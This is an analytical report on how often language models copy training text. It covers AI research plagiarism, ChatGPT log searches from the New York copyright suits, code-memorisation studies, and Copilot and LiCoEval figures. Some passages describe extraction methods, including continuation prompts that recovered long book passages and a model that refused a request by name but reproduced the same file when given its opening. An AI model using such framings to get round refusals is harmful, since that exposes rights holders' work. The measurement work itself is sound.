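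One of the published examples proposed a method called "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification" for estimating how confident a language model is. Each of its steps corresponded to a step in a 2023 paper, but the terms were different. For example, the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" had become a "resonance graph". A search for 50 matching characters, or even five matching words, could easily find nothing. Turnitin, the plagiarism checker many universities use, did not identify the source of any confirmed case.

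The 24% is less certain than the individual cases. With 50 documents, chance alone would allow a true rate between about 14% and 37%, and the documents were not a random sample of AI-written research. The experts knew they were looking for plagiarism and chose which three of five proposals to assess. They did not examine human proposals in the same way, so the study can't show whether AI systems borrow more than researchers do.

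Software that compares meaning can do better than word matching if it has the right paper to compare. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 existing papers as new proposals. Language models identified about 89% of the copies when given the original, but only 51% to 69% when they had to find it through an academic search engine.

*Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with 380 reworded versions of 95 recent papers. A filter based on matching words caught 85 of the 380. Most checks that used a language model as judge caught nearly all of them, but one that caught all 380 still rejected 359 after the researchers removed the original papers from the collection. The best check caught 367 and wrongly rejected only 1.5% of a set of new ideas. However, each search covered at most 20 papers, so the test avoided the difficulty of finding the source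 among millions.

### Laboratory prompts and real use

These rates depend on the mix of requests. Aerni and colleagues gave creative, argumentative and expository writing equal weight, but a service whose users mostly want encyclopedia-style explanations would have a higher average rate than one whose users mostly want stories. They also tested the models without the standing instructions that companies add to their chatbots. Adding a version of the instructions that Anthropic used for Claude lowered the overlap slightly.

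To check their results against real use, the researchers searched 72,839 answers from two public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. The overlap rates were similar to those for the laboratory prompts, although the models in these conversations were older. The choice of prompts alone is therefore unlikely to have produced the high rates of short matches. The comparison is weaker evidence about long copies, which are so rare that their frequency could depend heavily on a few unusual kinds of request.

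The collections are not a random sample of chatbot use either. Aerni and colleagues kept only the first exchange of each English conversation and excluded answers under 500 characters. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that WildChat's users were probably more technically minded than average, because they reached free chatbots through Hugging Face, a site for sharing machine-learning models. They had also agreed that their conversations might be published, which may have discouraged some requests.

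A few heavy users can also dominate a collection of chatbot conversations. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found one prompt template in 81,196 WildChat conversations, with only small changes each time. Aerni and colleagues removed identical prompts but not near-identical ones, so their WildChat figures may give some templates far more weight than they have among chatbot users as a whole.

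## Searches of real chatbot conversations in the New York lawsuits

Long copied passages are so rare in everyday chatbot answers that it takes millions of conversations to find more than a few, and usually only the company that runs the chatbot has that many. Outsiders gained access to such a collection through the copyright lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft that a federal court in New York is handling together. OpenAI had to produce tens of millions of ChatGPT conversations, and experts for both sides searched them for the plaintiffs' works. The plaintiffs include the Authors Guild, individual authors such as John Grisham and George R.R. Martin, and news publishers, including the New York Times, Ziff Davis (which owns CNET and PCMag), the Center for Investigative Reporting, the Intercept, and eight newspapers, one of which is the New York Daily News.

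Some of the results became public on 4 September 2026, when the parties asked the judge to decide central questions without a trial. The publishers were still waiting for a ruling in early November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). The figures come from legal briefs, where each side presents evidence that helps its case. Most of the plaintiffs' results are public because OpenAI and Microsoft quoted them to argue that copying is rare. Much of the plaintiffs' own account is redacted.

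### Where the conversations came from

In a July 2026 motion, the publishers, who file jointly as the News Plaintiffs, accuse OpenAI of withholding and destroying evidence (News Plaintiffs, 2026). According to the motion, they first asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI objected to the technical cost and proposed 20 million, which the publishers accepted as a first step. OpenAI then resisted handing over the whole sample, arguing in a December 2025 brief that the disclosure was disproportionate and that the court had given too little weight to users' privacy (OpenAI, 2025). The judge upheld the order for disclosure in January 2026.

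In March 2026, the magistrate judge supervising the exchange of evidence ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These conversations dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to block copied books and articles. Together with the earlier 20 million, they total 108 million, the size of the larger pool in OpenAI's briefs, so the two batches presumably make up that pool.

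The conversations all appear to come from the consumer version of ChatGPT. The News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI destroyed virtually all logs from its API, which other companies use to build its models into their products. OpenAI also told the court that it does not control its business customers' logs. The counts therefore do not measure how often those products copied text.

The experts also examined old models. The cases concern seven, from GPT-3, released in 2020, to GPT-4o mini, released in 2024.

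### Matches in ChatGPT and Copilot

OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion* (2026) gives the counts for news articles, and a separate OpenAI brief (2026) gives the counts for books. Microsoft (2026) reports a search of conversations with its chatbot Copilot, which uses OpenAI's models. The experts searched only for the *asserted works*, the articles and books that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of copying.

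| Works | Who searched | Conversations | Matches | Rate per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.8 million news articles | OpenAI's expert | 20 million, ChatGPT | 24 | 0.00012%, or 1 in 833,000 |
| 212 books | OpenAI's expert | 20 million, ChatGPT | 14 | 0.00007%, or 1 in 1.4 million |
| 212 books | The authors' side | 108 million, ChatGPT | 31 | 0.00003%, or 1 in 3.5 million |
| 212 books | The authors' expert | 8.2 million, Copilot | 24 | 0.00029%, or 1 in 342,000 |

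Chance has little effect on the size of these rates. If the true rate matches the observed one, repeating the search for news articles on another random sample of 20 million conversations would usually give a count between about 15 and 35. The choice of denominator matters more. The 20 million conversations contain 95 million ChatGPT outputs, so the 14 book passages amount to about 0.000015% of outputs, or one in 6.8 million. OpenAI mentions the 95 million outputs and the 0.00007% rate in the same sentence, but the rate is per conversation.

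OpenAI also quotes the rates that the publishers' experts found: 0.00011% for the Times and the Daily News group, 0.00002% for Ziff Davis, 0.000008% for the Center for Investigative Reporting and 0.000002% for the Intercept. It doesn't give the number of matches behind these rates, which cannot all be based on the same number of conversations. A single match in 20 million conversations would be 0.000005%, so the Intercept's lower rate must come from a larger pool, and it would fit two matches in 108 million. The Times rate probably comes from the 20 million, where it would mean 22 matches. In 108 million it would mean about 119, but OpenAI puts the total in all the parties' opening expert reports at 68.

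Each publisher's rate also covers only its own articles. The Intercept's rate may be lower because its archive is smaller, so it does not show that ChatGPT was less likely to reproduce any given Intercept article.

### How long the copied passages were

The longest verbatim passages from news articles had 29 and 43 words, according to OpenAI. Twelve of the 14 book passages had 32 words or fewer, and the other two had 67 and 122. At most two of the book passages would meet the usual 50-token standard (about 37 words), which is one per ten million conversations.

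OpenAI's news brief does not give the minimum match length. It must have been below 50 tokens in at least one search, or a 29-word passage could not have been the longest match. The book count includes near-verbatim passages as well as exact ones, while the Copilot count uses a threshold of 30 matching words. These differences make close comparisons of the rates risky.

OpenAI writes that none of the 14 passages represented more than 0.017% of a book, but this is inconsistent with the lengths of the passages and books. A passage of 122 words would be 0.017% of a book with about 718,000 words. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*, a very long novel, has about 306,000 by the brief's figures. In a novel of 100,000 words, 122 words would be 0.12%, which is still a tiny share but seven times the stated maximum.

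Another surprise is that the rate for books is lower in the larger pool, most of which predates OpenAI's filter. If the authors' 31 matches include all 14 that OpenAI's expert found, the other 88 million conversations contain only 17, or one in 5.2 million. The two sides may have counted differently, and people may have used ChatGPT differently in its first months, so the lower rate doesn't show that the filter made copying more common.

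The rate for Copilot is four times the rate OpenAI's expert found for the same books in ChatGPT. The 30-word threshold does not explain the difference, since it is at least as strict as the one OpenAI's expert seems to have used. Copilot can draw on web pages, so some of its matches may be text it found online. Microsoft gives the number of conversations but doesn't explain how they were chosen. The authors' expert, Shawn Shan, found no copied text in the logs from 202 of the 212 books, so all the matches came from at most ten books. Extraction tests show a similar pattern, with most of the copied text coming from a few works.

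### What the rates leave out

Aerni and colleagues had found far more copying in ordinary chatbot answers. Copied passages of at least 170 words or so appeared in one answer in 10,000, and even that is about 80 times the rate for news articles in the ChatGPT logs.

Much of the difference arises because Aerni and colleagues counted matches with any page in a large web collection, while the experts in New York looked only for particular articles and books. The experts would not have counted a page from another novel, a Reuters story or a function from an open-source project. The share of ChatGPT conversations that contain any copied copyrighted text must be higher than 0.00012%, but the logs do not show how much higher.

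Many of the asserted articles are also unlikely to come up in conversation because they are old. OpenAI says the Times published over 95% of its asserted works before OpenAI was founded in November 2015, and two thirds before 1981. The works include sports results from July 1941. OpenAI cites their age to argue that ChatGPT does not compete with current news. But their age also makes the log count a poor guide to how often ChatGPT reproduces recent articles, which users are more likely to ask about.

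The rate across all conversations is a poor guide to the risk for a particular kind of request. Most people don't use ChatGPT to read old newspaper articles, as OpenAI argues. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 asks for the text of an asserted article. The 20 million conversations would then contain 200 such requests, and if all 24 matches came from them, ChatGPT would have copied text in 12% of them. The true number of such requests is not public, so it is unclear whether the overall rate is low because ChatGPT rarely copies articles on request or because few users request them.

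OpenAI's expert also examined the 68 alleged copies in the larger pool and found that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63 of them. If so, most of these users probably knew which work the text came from, either because they had named it or because the answer did. OpenAI uses the finding to argue that ChatGPT did not hide the source. The finding also suggests that the case many writers worry about, in which a user unknowingly receives somebody else's paragraph, is not typical.

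Even a very low rate can produce many copies. The news plaintiffs allege that OpenAI put tens of billions of consumer conversations into compressed storage. At the sample's rates, ten billion conversations would contain about 12,000 passages from the publishers' articles and 7,000 from the 212 books, most of them a sentence or two long.

### The experts' laboratory tests

The experts also prompted the models themselves, and these tests recovered more text.

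| Who ran the test | Method | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | Prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles | More than 68,000 outputs | No copies |
| OpenAI's expert | Adversarial prompts for 19 articles, one per outlet | More than 9,400 prompts | 2.3% of the text on average |
| Experts for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis | Attempts to force the models to reproduce articles | More than 250 million prompts | Partial copies of under 2.6% of the works, with under 4.4% of each recovered on average |
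| The authors' expert | Mostly passages from the books, with an instruction to continue word for word | 5.3 million prompts | A 30-word match for under 1% of prompts, and a longest run of 1,899 words |

OpenAI reports the results of the three tests on news. For the fourth test, OpenAI gives the longest run of matching text, and Microsoft gives the share of prompts that produced a match.

The test on 710 articles is the closest to ordinary use. It produced 68,000 outputs, about 96 per article, and found no copies. That result is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 23,000, so it does not establish a rate as low as the one in the logs. It suggests, though, that asking about an article is usually not enough to recover its text. If about 2.6% of the 710 articles were partly recoverable, as in the publishers' test, that would be about 18 articles, and the prompts did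 not produce a copy of any of them.

OpenAI's adversarial test used about 500 prompts per article but covered only 19 articles. An average of 2.3% could mean that the models reproduced a little of each article, or 44% of one and none of the others, and the difference would matter a great deal to a publisher.

The largest test, with 250 million prompts, used non-public versions of GPT and settings that ChatGPT users cannot change. It is therefore a better measure of what the models had memorised than of what a customer would see. The percentages are low, but the Times alone asserts claims over 6.03 million articles, and 2.6% of that would be about 157,000. The typical recovery was still a fragment, since 4.4% of a 1,000-word article is 44 words.

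The 1,899-word run from *A Game of Thrones* is the strongest evidence of memorisation in these briefs. According to Microsoft, Shan's prompts contained passages hundreds of words long, so the model could not have copied a run of that length from the prompt, and six pages of a novel would not match by chance. OpenAI stresses that the run is only 0.62% of the book, but that figure covers the single longest run, not all the text the prompts recovered together.

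Ahmed and colleagues had recovered nothing from the same novel when they gave GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, only the opening. The two tests used different models, and Shan could also start from passages throughout the book.

Microsoft argues that Shan's test proves at most that a skilled and motivated expert can extract small amounts of text. This fairly describes the effort involved, and the log counts support the view that ordinary users rarely see such passages. The argument is less convincing about what the models contain, since the 1,899 words must still have come from the weights.

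### The dispute over deleted conversations

The publishers do not accept that the 20 million conversations are a fair sample. News Plaintiffs make three main complaints about them.

The publishers argue that OpenAI should have kept its logs from December 2023, when the Times sued. They allege that it instead compressed tens of billions of conversations, making them impossible to search, and deleted billions more, including chats that users had deleted or had held in a mode that does not save them. In May 2025, the court ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI publicly opposed the order as a threat to users' privacy, and the publishers claim that deletions continued after it. Both sides later agreed that OpenAI would no longer have to keep new logs after 26 September 2025, but the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and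 Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) left in place the duty to keep those already saved.

The publishers also object that OpenAI replaced some of the conversations they had selected. OpenAI had deleted more than a million of them, about 5% of the sample, and replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The News Plaintiffs describe the total as 10%, or over two million, but their two figures add up to a little over 1.7 million, or about 9%.

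Their third complaint is about redactions. When OpenAI first produced the sample in December 2025, an AI tool had removed names and other details in more than 19 billion places, an average of about 950 per conversation. The magistrate judge called the data "unusable". OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions in January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers say this version still hides some of their names and web addresses, which makes searching harder.

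The replacements alone could not have made common copying look rare. For the true number of news matches to be 240 instead of 24, the missing 9% of conversations would have to contain copied text about 100 times as often as the rest. That could only happen if OpenAI had selectively deleted conversations with copied text, and the public part of the motion gives no count showing that it did. Redactions could have a larger effect, because blacking out a name within a copied paragraph breaks the match just as changing a word does.

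The billions of older deletions are harder to assess. If people were more likely to delete a chat or use the unsaved mode when trying to get around a paywall, the surviving logs would contain too few examples of copying. There is no public evidence on whether people did this. OpenAI argues that the sample represents the same body of conversations as the other datasets the publishers wanted.

The News Plaintiffs have asked the court to bar OpenAI from using the sample and to treat "substantial and systematic" copying in the logs as established. Such an order would penalise OpenAI for how it handled the evidence, but would not provide a different rate of copying. The court had not ruled on the request when the parties filed their September briefs. In October, OpenAI repeated the count of 24 in its reply to the publishers' case, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment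 motion* (2026).

### What the plaintiffs say about memorisation

OpenAI may have measured copying itself long before the experts did. News Plaintiffs describe an internal programme called Project Giraffe, which began in May 2022, before ChatGPT existed. They write that OpenAI built tools under it to search its training data for the publishers' articles and to remove personal details from conversations. By June 2023 it had a searchable collection of 78 million conversations. OpenAI had told the court that it had no efficient way to run such searches, and estimated that building one would take considerable time and money.

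A company witness, Vincent Monaco, described these tools in April 2026, when the court ordered him to testify a second time. OpenAI's findings remain blacked out. OpenAI told the court that the project had tried to answer a different but closely related question to the publishers'. The results could be valuable because OpenAI knows what is in its training data and could see far more conversations than any outside expert. But the project's existence does not show that copying was common, since a company might also build such tools because even rare copies are a legal risk.

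In a separate motion on 194 books, the authors state that the models reproduce their copyrighted material for users, but redactions cover nearly all of the supporting passage (Class Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI claims the authors have admitted that ChatGPT does not give users even excerpts of their books. That cannot be literally true, because OpenAI's own expert found 14 excerpts in the logs.

Class Plaintiffs also quote a statement in an OpenAI presentation that the training objective makes models "want to regurgitate" their training text. The statement describes what training rewards, but it does not show how often a finished model reproduces a passage.

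OpenAI accepts that a model can memorise a passage from a book or article that appears hundreds of times in its training data, but calls this highly unusual. Microsoft goes further and calls "memorization" a misnomer, arguing that people infer it from a model's outputs rather than observe it in the model. Cooper and colleagues' probability tests on open-weight models make Microsoft's argument hard to defend.

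The publishers' largest figures concern training data. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* describes how the publishers tested whether the companies had a copy of an article. For the Times and the Daily News group, 80% of the article's three-word sequences had to appear in the companies' copy, and the two texts had to share a run of 16 words. Ziff Davis counted an article as an exact match if 95% of its words were in the copy, and used a looser test for revised versions. By OpenAI's account, the publishers' experts concluded that it had trained on 6.3 million of the 10.8 million articles. A model can train on an article without reproducing it, so that number does not measure how often ChatGPT copied one.

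### Copying through web browsing

The publishers are at least as concerned about articles that ChatGPT fetches during a conversation. OpenAI added web browsing in early 2023. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT first receives links and short extracts from Microsoft's search engine Bing, then requests only the pages that seem relevant. The user does not see the excerpts taken from those pages, and OpenAI says the model limits how many words from any one source appear in the answer.

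OpenAI also argues that over 96% of the alleged copies made through browsing were only Bing's short extracts, obtained without a request to the publisher's site. That percentage covers copies the system makes for its own use and does not measure how often users received a publisher's sentences.

The log counts are also weak evidence on that question. OpenAI reports its 24 news matches without separating text that came from the model's weights from text on a fetched web page. News Plaintiffs say that the 20 million conversations and one set produced in May 2026 are the only logs that include any browsing. They also claim that OpenAI's deletions and replacements left too few conversations with browsing in the sample, but the percentages that would support this are blacked out. If they are right, the count could be accurate for memorised text but understate how often users of a chatbot with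 web search receive copied text.

Some people evidently want the articles themselves. According to PPC Land, the publishers' brief lists chatbots that outsiders built on OpenAI's platform, with names such as Bypass Paywall and Remove Paywall. How often those tools reproduced articles word for word is not public. For now, the publishers are pursuing their claims about browsing and copied answers only against Microsoft, because they want the court to decide first whether OpenAI may rely on the logs.

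## Attempts to recover training code from models

The searches of ChatGPT logs covered articles and books, so they don't measure how often language models reproduce source code. Researchers have measured this mainly on open-weight models, either by letting a model write code freely or by giving it the start of a known file. Their results range from 0.3% of functions to 57% of outputs. Much of that gap comes from differences in what each study counts as a match, which matters even more for code than for prose.

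### Forced and distinctive matches

A novelist can describe a ferry crossing in countless ways, but a Python programmer who wants to check whether a number is even will usually write `return n % 2 == 0`. The rules of the language fix part of that line, and habit fixes most of the rest. Longer passages can be almost as predictable. A data-analysis script might begin like this:

```
import os
import sys
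import json
import numpy as np
import pandas as pd
import matplotlib.pyplot as plt
```

These six lines load standard tools, and the abbreviations `np`, `pd` and `plt` are conventional. A model that has learned these conventions could easily write the same lines for a new script, and they would match many existing files.

In 2021, GitHub Copilot reproduced a function from the 1990s shooter game Quake III, comments included, although the code is under the GPL, as a forum commenter recalls in *you literally have access to all the code in the world*. The function computes the inverse square root of a number (1/√x), which games constantly need, for example to work out lighting, and which used to be slow to compute. Quake's programmers found a shortcut that treats the number's bits as an integer, halves it and subtracts the result from a constant: `i = 0x5f3759df - ( i >> 1 );`. According to Scientific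 American's *The mathematical mystery inside the legendary ’90s shooter Quake 3*, the trick might have stayed hidden if the game's source code had not become public.

Quake's constant is a strong sign of copying. In *Amazon's CodeWhisperer*, a reader comment on the news site LWN, khim (2022) points out that a different number, 0x5f375a86, works best for this algorithm. The two numbers are only 167 apart, and those between them work almost equally well, so a programmer who derived the method independently would be unlikely to pick Quake's unless they needed exactly the same results as Quake.

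The comments are even harder to explain without copying. A copy of the function published by CppDepend, a maker of code-analysis software, includes the remark "evil floating point bit level hacking" and a disabled line for a second round of the calculation. The computer ignores both, so a programmer would not need to write either one to make the function work.

A rule that counts any six identical lines as copying would flag the import list but miss the line with Quake's constant if it appeared alone. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* proposes a threshold based on probability instead. The tester measures how likely the model is to generate similar text that was not in its training data, and counts a passage as extracted only if its probability exceeds the threshold set by that comparison. The import list would probably not count as extracted, because it is just as predictable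 in a new file.

The source of a distinctive match is especially hard to identify in code, because programmers copy whole projects into new repositories and paste functions from one project into another, sometimes with a different licence or none. Tutorials also reprint the Quake function. A developer who excludes every repository labelled GPL could therefore still train a model on GPL code.

### Code written without a prompt

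*Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the earliest large measurements. It used CodeParrot, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on about 5 million Python files. The researchers had the model write 20,000 pieces of code of up to 512 tokens each, with no prompt, and counted a match when at least six consecutive lines were identical to lines in the training data. About 57% of the outputs contained a match, compared with 43% for a version with 110 million parameters.

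CodeParrot's outputs contained 40,125 different matching snippets. The researchers classified a random sample of 381. They then repeated the experiment, using function definitions from files outside the training data as prompts, and classified another 381 snippets.

| Content of the matching snippets | No prompt | Function definition as prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Licence or copyright notice | 57% | 58% |
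| Import statements | 34% | 29% |
| Other program logic | up to 29% | up to 50% |
| Configuration | 10% | 14% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because a snippet can belong to several categories. Prompting with a function definition produced more copied program logic, but licence notices remained common because the model often finished the function and then began what looked like a new file.

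The 57% figure counts any output that contains a match, even a single licence notice, so it doesn't mean that more than half of the generated code was copied. A person who puts the Apache licence at the top of an original program would also produce a match. Such notices are especially likely when the model writes without a prompt, because it starts as if at the top of a file. Yang and colleagues did not run the same search on new code written by people, which would have shown how many matches are normal.

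As with prose, snippets that occurred more often in the training data appeared more often in the outputs. The correlation was 0.80, even though CodeParrot's developers had removed identical files.

The researchers also tested two larger models, InCoder and StarCoder. From 20,000 outputs per model, they picked the 100 most likely to contain memorised code and searched for them on GitHub, the site that hosts many open-source projects. They found matching code for 81 of InCoder's outputs and 75 of StarCoder's. Because they searched for only the likeliest candidates, they could establish only that at least about 0.4% of each model's outputs contained such code.

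One of StarCoder's outputs matched a file on GitHub, including several cryptocurrency addresses, except for an email address. StarCoder's developers had replaced email addresses in the training data, so the model had probably memorised the altered copy. Like Quake's constant, a random-looking cryptocurrency address is distinctive because a model could hardly guess it from the surrounding code.

### Continuing known files

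A prefix prompt tests whether a model can continue a particular file. In *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2023) began with Python files that had at least five duplicates on GitHub. They gave CodeGen-2B-Mono, a model specialised in Python, 100 tokens from a file and kept the passage only if the model correctly produced the next 50. They collected 1,000 such passages, then tested several models with 50-token prompts.

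The highest rate was 47%, from the 16-billion-parameter version of the same model. This figure applies only to passages that a related model had already completed, so it is not an estimate for Python code in general. CodeGen-2B-Mono had completed all of the passages with the longer prompt but completed only 30% of them with the shorter one.

The set is more useful for comparing kinds of content and sizes of model:

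| Content | Passages | Completed by the 350-million-parameter model | Completed by the 16-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionaries and other stored data | 135 | 38% | 69% |
| Licence notices | 13 | 15% | 54% |
| Documentation | 86 | 3% | 44% |
| Program logic | 679 | 6% | 44% |
| Tests | 87 | 2% | 43% |

A dictionary in Python is a collection of paired items, such as countries and their dialling codes. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that models memorise dictionaries because dictionaries contain few general patterns to learn. If so, completing a dictionary is better evidence of memorisation than completing an ordinary loop. The smaller model completed few passages other than dictionaries. The result for licence notices is based on only 13 passages.

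Catal, Rani and Gall (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, avoided some of these selection problems by fine-tuning six existing code models on 25 popular Python projects that were newer than all of the models. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of each of 3,000 random passages and checked whether any of five attempts produced the next 50. They excluded passages that the model could already complete before fine-tuning.

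The models memorised licence notices far more often than any other category, although these made up only 0.7% of the test passages (about 21 passages). The models were also more likely to memorise frequent or simple passages. Copies of control-flow code, such as loops and conditions, usually contained small changes, so a search for exact matches would have missed most of them.

The result for licence notices may be too high because new projects use old licences, which were probably already in the models' training data. If a model had a 10% chance of completing a notice before fine-tuning, five attempts would all fail 59% of the time, and the notice could then wrongly count as newly memorised.

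### Subtracting what a model could already write

The most informative recent study, *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026), compares versions of the same model saved before and after it trained on a set of code. The models were OLMo-3, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, StarCoder and CrystalCoder. The code was in Python, Java, C, Rust and Go.

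They selected functions of 10 to 50 lines and had a language model discard those without meaningful logic, which removed much of the boilerplate that dominated Yang's results. For most datasets, they tested 5,000 functions. Each prompt contained up to 250 tokens of preceding code, followed by the function's opening line, which gives its name and inputs. An output counted as near-verbatim if it scored at least 0.75 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 1 based on shared runs of one to four tokens.

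On one Python dataset, the later version of the 32-billion-parameter model reproduced 1.6% of the functions nearly verbatim. The earlier version, which had not yet trained on this dataset and so served as a control, reproduced 1.2%. About 25 of the 5,000 functions (0.5%) were reproduced by the later version but not the earlier one. Across all models and languages, this figure ranged from 0.3% to 1.0%.

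The earlier version's matches may not be coincidences, because this Python dataset consists of rewritten code and the model may have already trained on closely related code. The other OLMo datasets had also appeared in earlier training, so the earlier version could have memorised some of the functions that the comparison subtracts. For Rust, it already reproduced 4.3% of the functions. The range of 0.3% to 1.0% therefore measures only what the models memorised in the last stage of training, and the total memorised is probably higher.

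Meeus and colleagues also looked for functions that a model had rewritten too thoroughly for text comparison to detect. An AI coding agent wrote ten test inputs for each function and ran both the original and the model's version. The researchers counted the two as equivalent if at least 80% of the results were identical. They then excluded near-verbatim copies and functions for which the earlier model also wrote an equivalent.

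In one case, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. The later model produced the same values in differently organised code, with a BLEU score of only 0.26. Its results matched those of the original function on 80% of the inputs, while the earlier model's matched on none. For the larger OLMo model, 1.0% to 3.4% of functions met this standard, compared with 0.3% to 0.5% for StarCoder and CrystalCoder.

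Some of these cases may reflect better programming ability rather than memorization, because the later version had also trained on a lot of other code. The city values are much harder to explain that way. Such copying may not infringe copyright, which does not cover methods, but it could worry a company whose private code ends up in training data.

For the larger OLMo model, about two thirds of the functions the test flagged for similar text did not behave like the originals. The models had often reproduced boilerplate or documentation but not the underlying logic. Python functions with high textual overlap had an average of 4.8 near-duplicates in the training data, compared with 0.2 for functions that matched in neither text nor behaviour.

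These rates come from models with at most 32 billion parameters. Leading production models also memorise some code. Meeus and colleagues note that OpenAI retracted SWE-Bench Verified, a test based on real software problems, after finding that frontier models reproduced its reference solutions verbatim or nearly so. These solutions come from public projects and are widely discussed, so the finding is weak evidence of how often models copy less well-known code.

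### Adafruit's test of its own code

Adafruit, which sells electronics kits and publishes open-source software for them, tested models on its own code in 2026. Its managing director, Phillip Torrone, reported the results of 332 probes of open-weight models, according to AI Productivity's *Adafruit Tests Show LLMs Reproduce Open-Source Code Verbatim at High Rates*. In the best-known result, Qwen2.5 14B reproduced 53% of `stats.py`, an example script for a small display.

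The 53% figure is for a single file, `stats.py`, which was unusually favourable for extraction. Beginners often copy popular example scripts into their own projects, so a model may have trained on hundreds of versions. The average for Adafruit's code was probably much lower. AI Productivity reports an overlap of about 0.15% for textbooks and rates 10 to 100 times higher for code, or roughly 1.5% to 15%.

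AI Productivity mentions no negative control, such as a new script for a similar display. That script would use many of the same imports and commands, so its overlap would show how much of the 53% a model could produce without having memorised the file. AI Productivity also does not give the length of the matching runs, many of which could be standard commands.

Torrone's finding that models memorise code far more than prose also seems to contradict Al-Kaswan and colleagues, who concluded that code models memorise less. Neither comparison is entirely fair. Torrone compared popular scripts with textbooks, which people are less likely to copy in full. Al-Kaswan and colleagues used a separate set of prose passages, selected with a different model and drawn from the Pile, which itself contains code. A better comparison would use code and prose with the same number of copies in the training data.

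Torrone also found that the wording of the request affected whether a model refused. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B refused about 60% of the time when asked to reproduce a file by name. When given the first 40% of the same file and asked to continue, it never refused, and AI Productivity describes the output as identical to the original. Programmers ask coding assistants to continue an open file far more often than they ask them to recite a named one.

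## How often coding assistants copy on ordinary tasks

In the extraction tests, researchers chose files they hoped a model had memorised. Programmers at work mostly want code for their own project, so copying should be rarer. Searching the suggestions that working programmers receive would measure this directly, but usually only the assistant's developer can do that. GitHub published a count from such a search in 2021. Academic researchers approximate everyday work by taking a function from an existing project, deleting its body and asking a model to write it again.

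### Copilot suggestions to GitHub's own staff

Nearly 300 employees used Copilot in their daily work during its early development. GitHub (2021) examined the 453,780 Python suggestions they received over 396 "user weeks". A user week is a calendar week in which one person used Copilot on Python code.

Software first searched for runs of at least 60 "words" that a suggestion shared with Copilot's training code. Brackets and punctuation marks counted as words, so 60 words made about six lines. The run could include code the programmer had already typed, since Copilot might have suggested that code too.

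The search flagged 473 suggestions, or 0.10%. A GitHub engineer sorted them by hand and removed 288 that nearly repeated another flagged suggestion. Another 144 were repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the prime numbers, or code that had almost no other sensible way to write it. The engineer called the remaining 41 "recitations".

That is 0.009% of suggestions, or one in 11,000. An average user would see one recitation about every ten weeks, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 13 weeks. The rate per suggestion is too low because the engineer removed repeats from the count of recitations but not from the total number of suggestions. If the repeats contained the same proportion of recitations as the other flagged suggestions, there were about 105 recitations, or one in 4,300 suggestions.

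CodeParrot, by contrast, produced a six-line match in 57% of its outputs. The match lengths are similar, so much of the gap probably comes from the difference in tasks. CodeParrot wrote without a prompt, while Copilot usually added a short piece to a partly written program.

Copilot's recitations also tended to come near the start of a file, where it had little specific code to work from. All 41 matched code in at least ten training files, and 35 matched code in more than a hundred. In one case, Copilot suggested starting an empty file with the text of the GPL, which appeared more than 700,000 times in its training data. GitHub later made Copilot wait until a file contained a minimum amount of code before suggesting more, which would have prevented some of these suggestions.

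The participants were professional developers at GitHub and Microsoft. People who write many short scripts or class exercises might see more copying. One recitation came almost entirely from robotics coursework that students had uploaded in several versions.

GitHub has since published only a looser figure. In a post introducing a tool that shows the source of matching code, GitHub (2023) put matches at less than 1% of suggestions and added that they are not evenly spread across uses. The company's current documentation, *code referencing*, repeats the figure. For suggestions that appear as a programmer types, the tool checks only those the programmer accepts and hasn't altered.

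### Fourteen models on widely reused functions

Xu and colleagues built the LiCoEval benchmark from functions with a clear licence. They searched an archive of more than 173 million code repositories for Python files that state their licence at the top, then ranked the files by how many projects contain them. From the most widely reused files, they took functions that were long and complex enough, by their standard, to rule out independent creation. They removed duplicates, functions marked as copied from elsewhere and functions with two licences, which left 4,187 functions. Half of these come from files that appear in at least 54 projects, and one file appears in 42,476.

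Each model received the file's opening comments and imports, along with the function's first line and description. It then wrote the function body once, always choosing the most probable token. The output counted as a copy if it also met the standard's tests for similar text and an identical comment. When a model produced a copy, the researchers asked it which licence applied.

| Model | Copies among 4,187 functions | Correct licence, permissive code | Correct licence, copyleft code |
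|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral 22B | 91 (2.17%) | 77% of 87 | 0 of 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 (2.01%) | 71% of 79 | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-4o | 47 (1.12%) | 85% of 41 | 0 of 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41 (0.98%) | 62% of 39 | 0 of 2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 37 (0.88%) | 0% of 36 | 0 of 1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29 (0.69%) | 81% of 26 | 0 of 3 |
| WizardCoder Python 13B | 27 (0.64%) | 4% of 26 | 0 of 1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 25 (0.60%) | 82% of 22 | 0 of 3 |
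| Qwen2 7B | 20 (0.48%) | 95% of 20 | no copies |
| CodeQwen1.5 7B | 17 (0.41%) | 24% of 17 | no copies |
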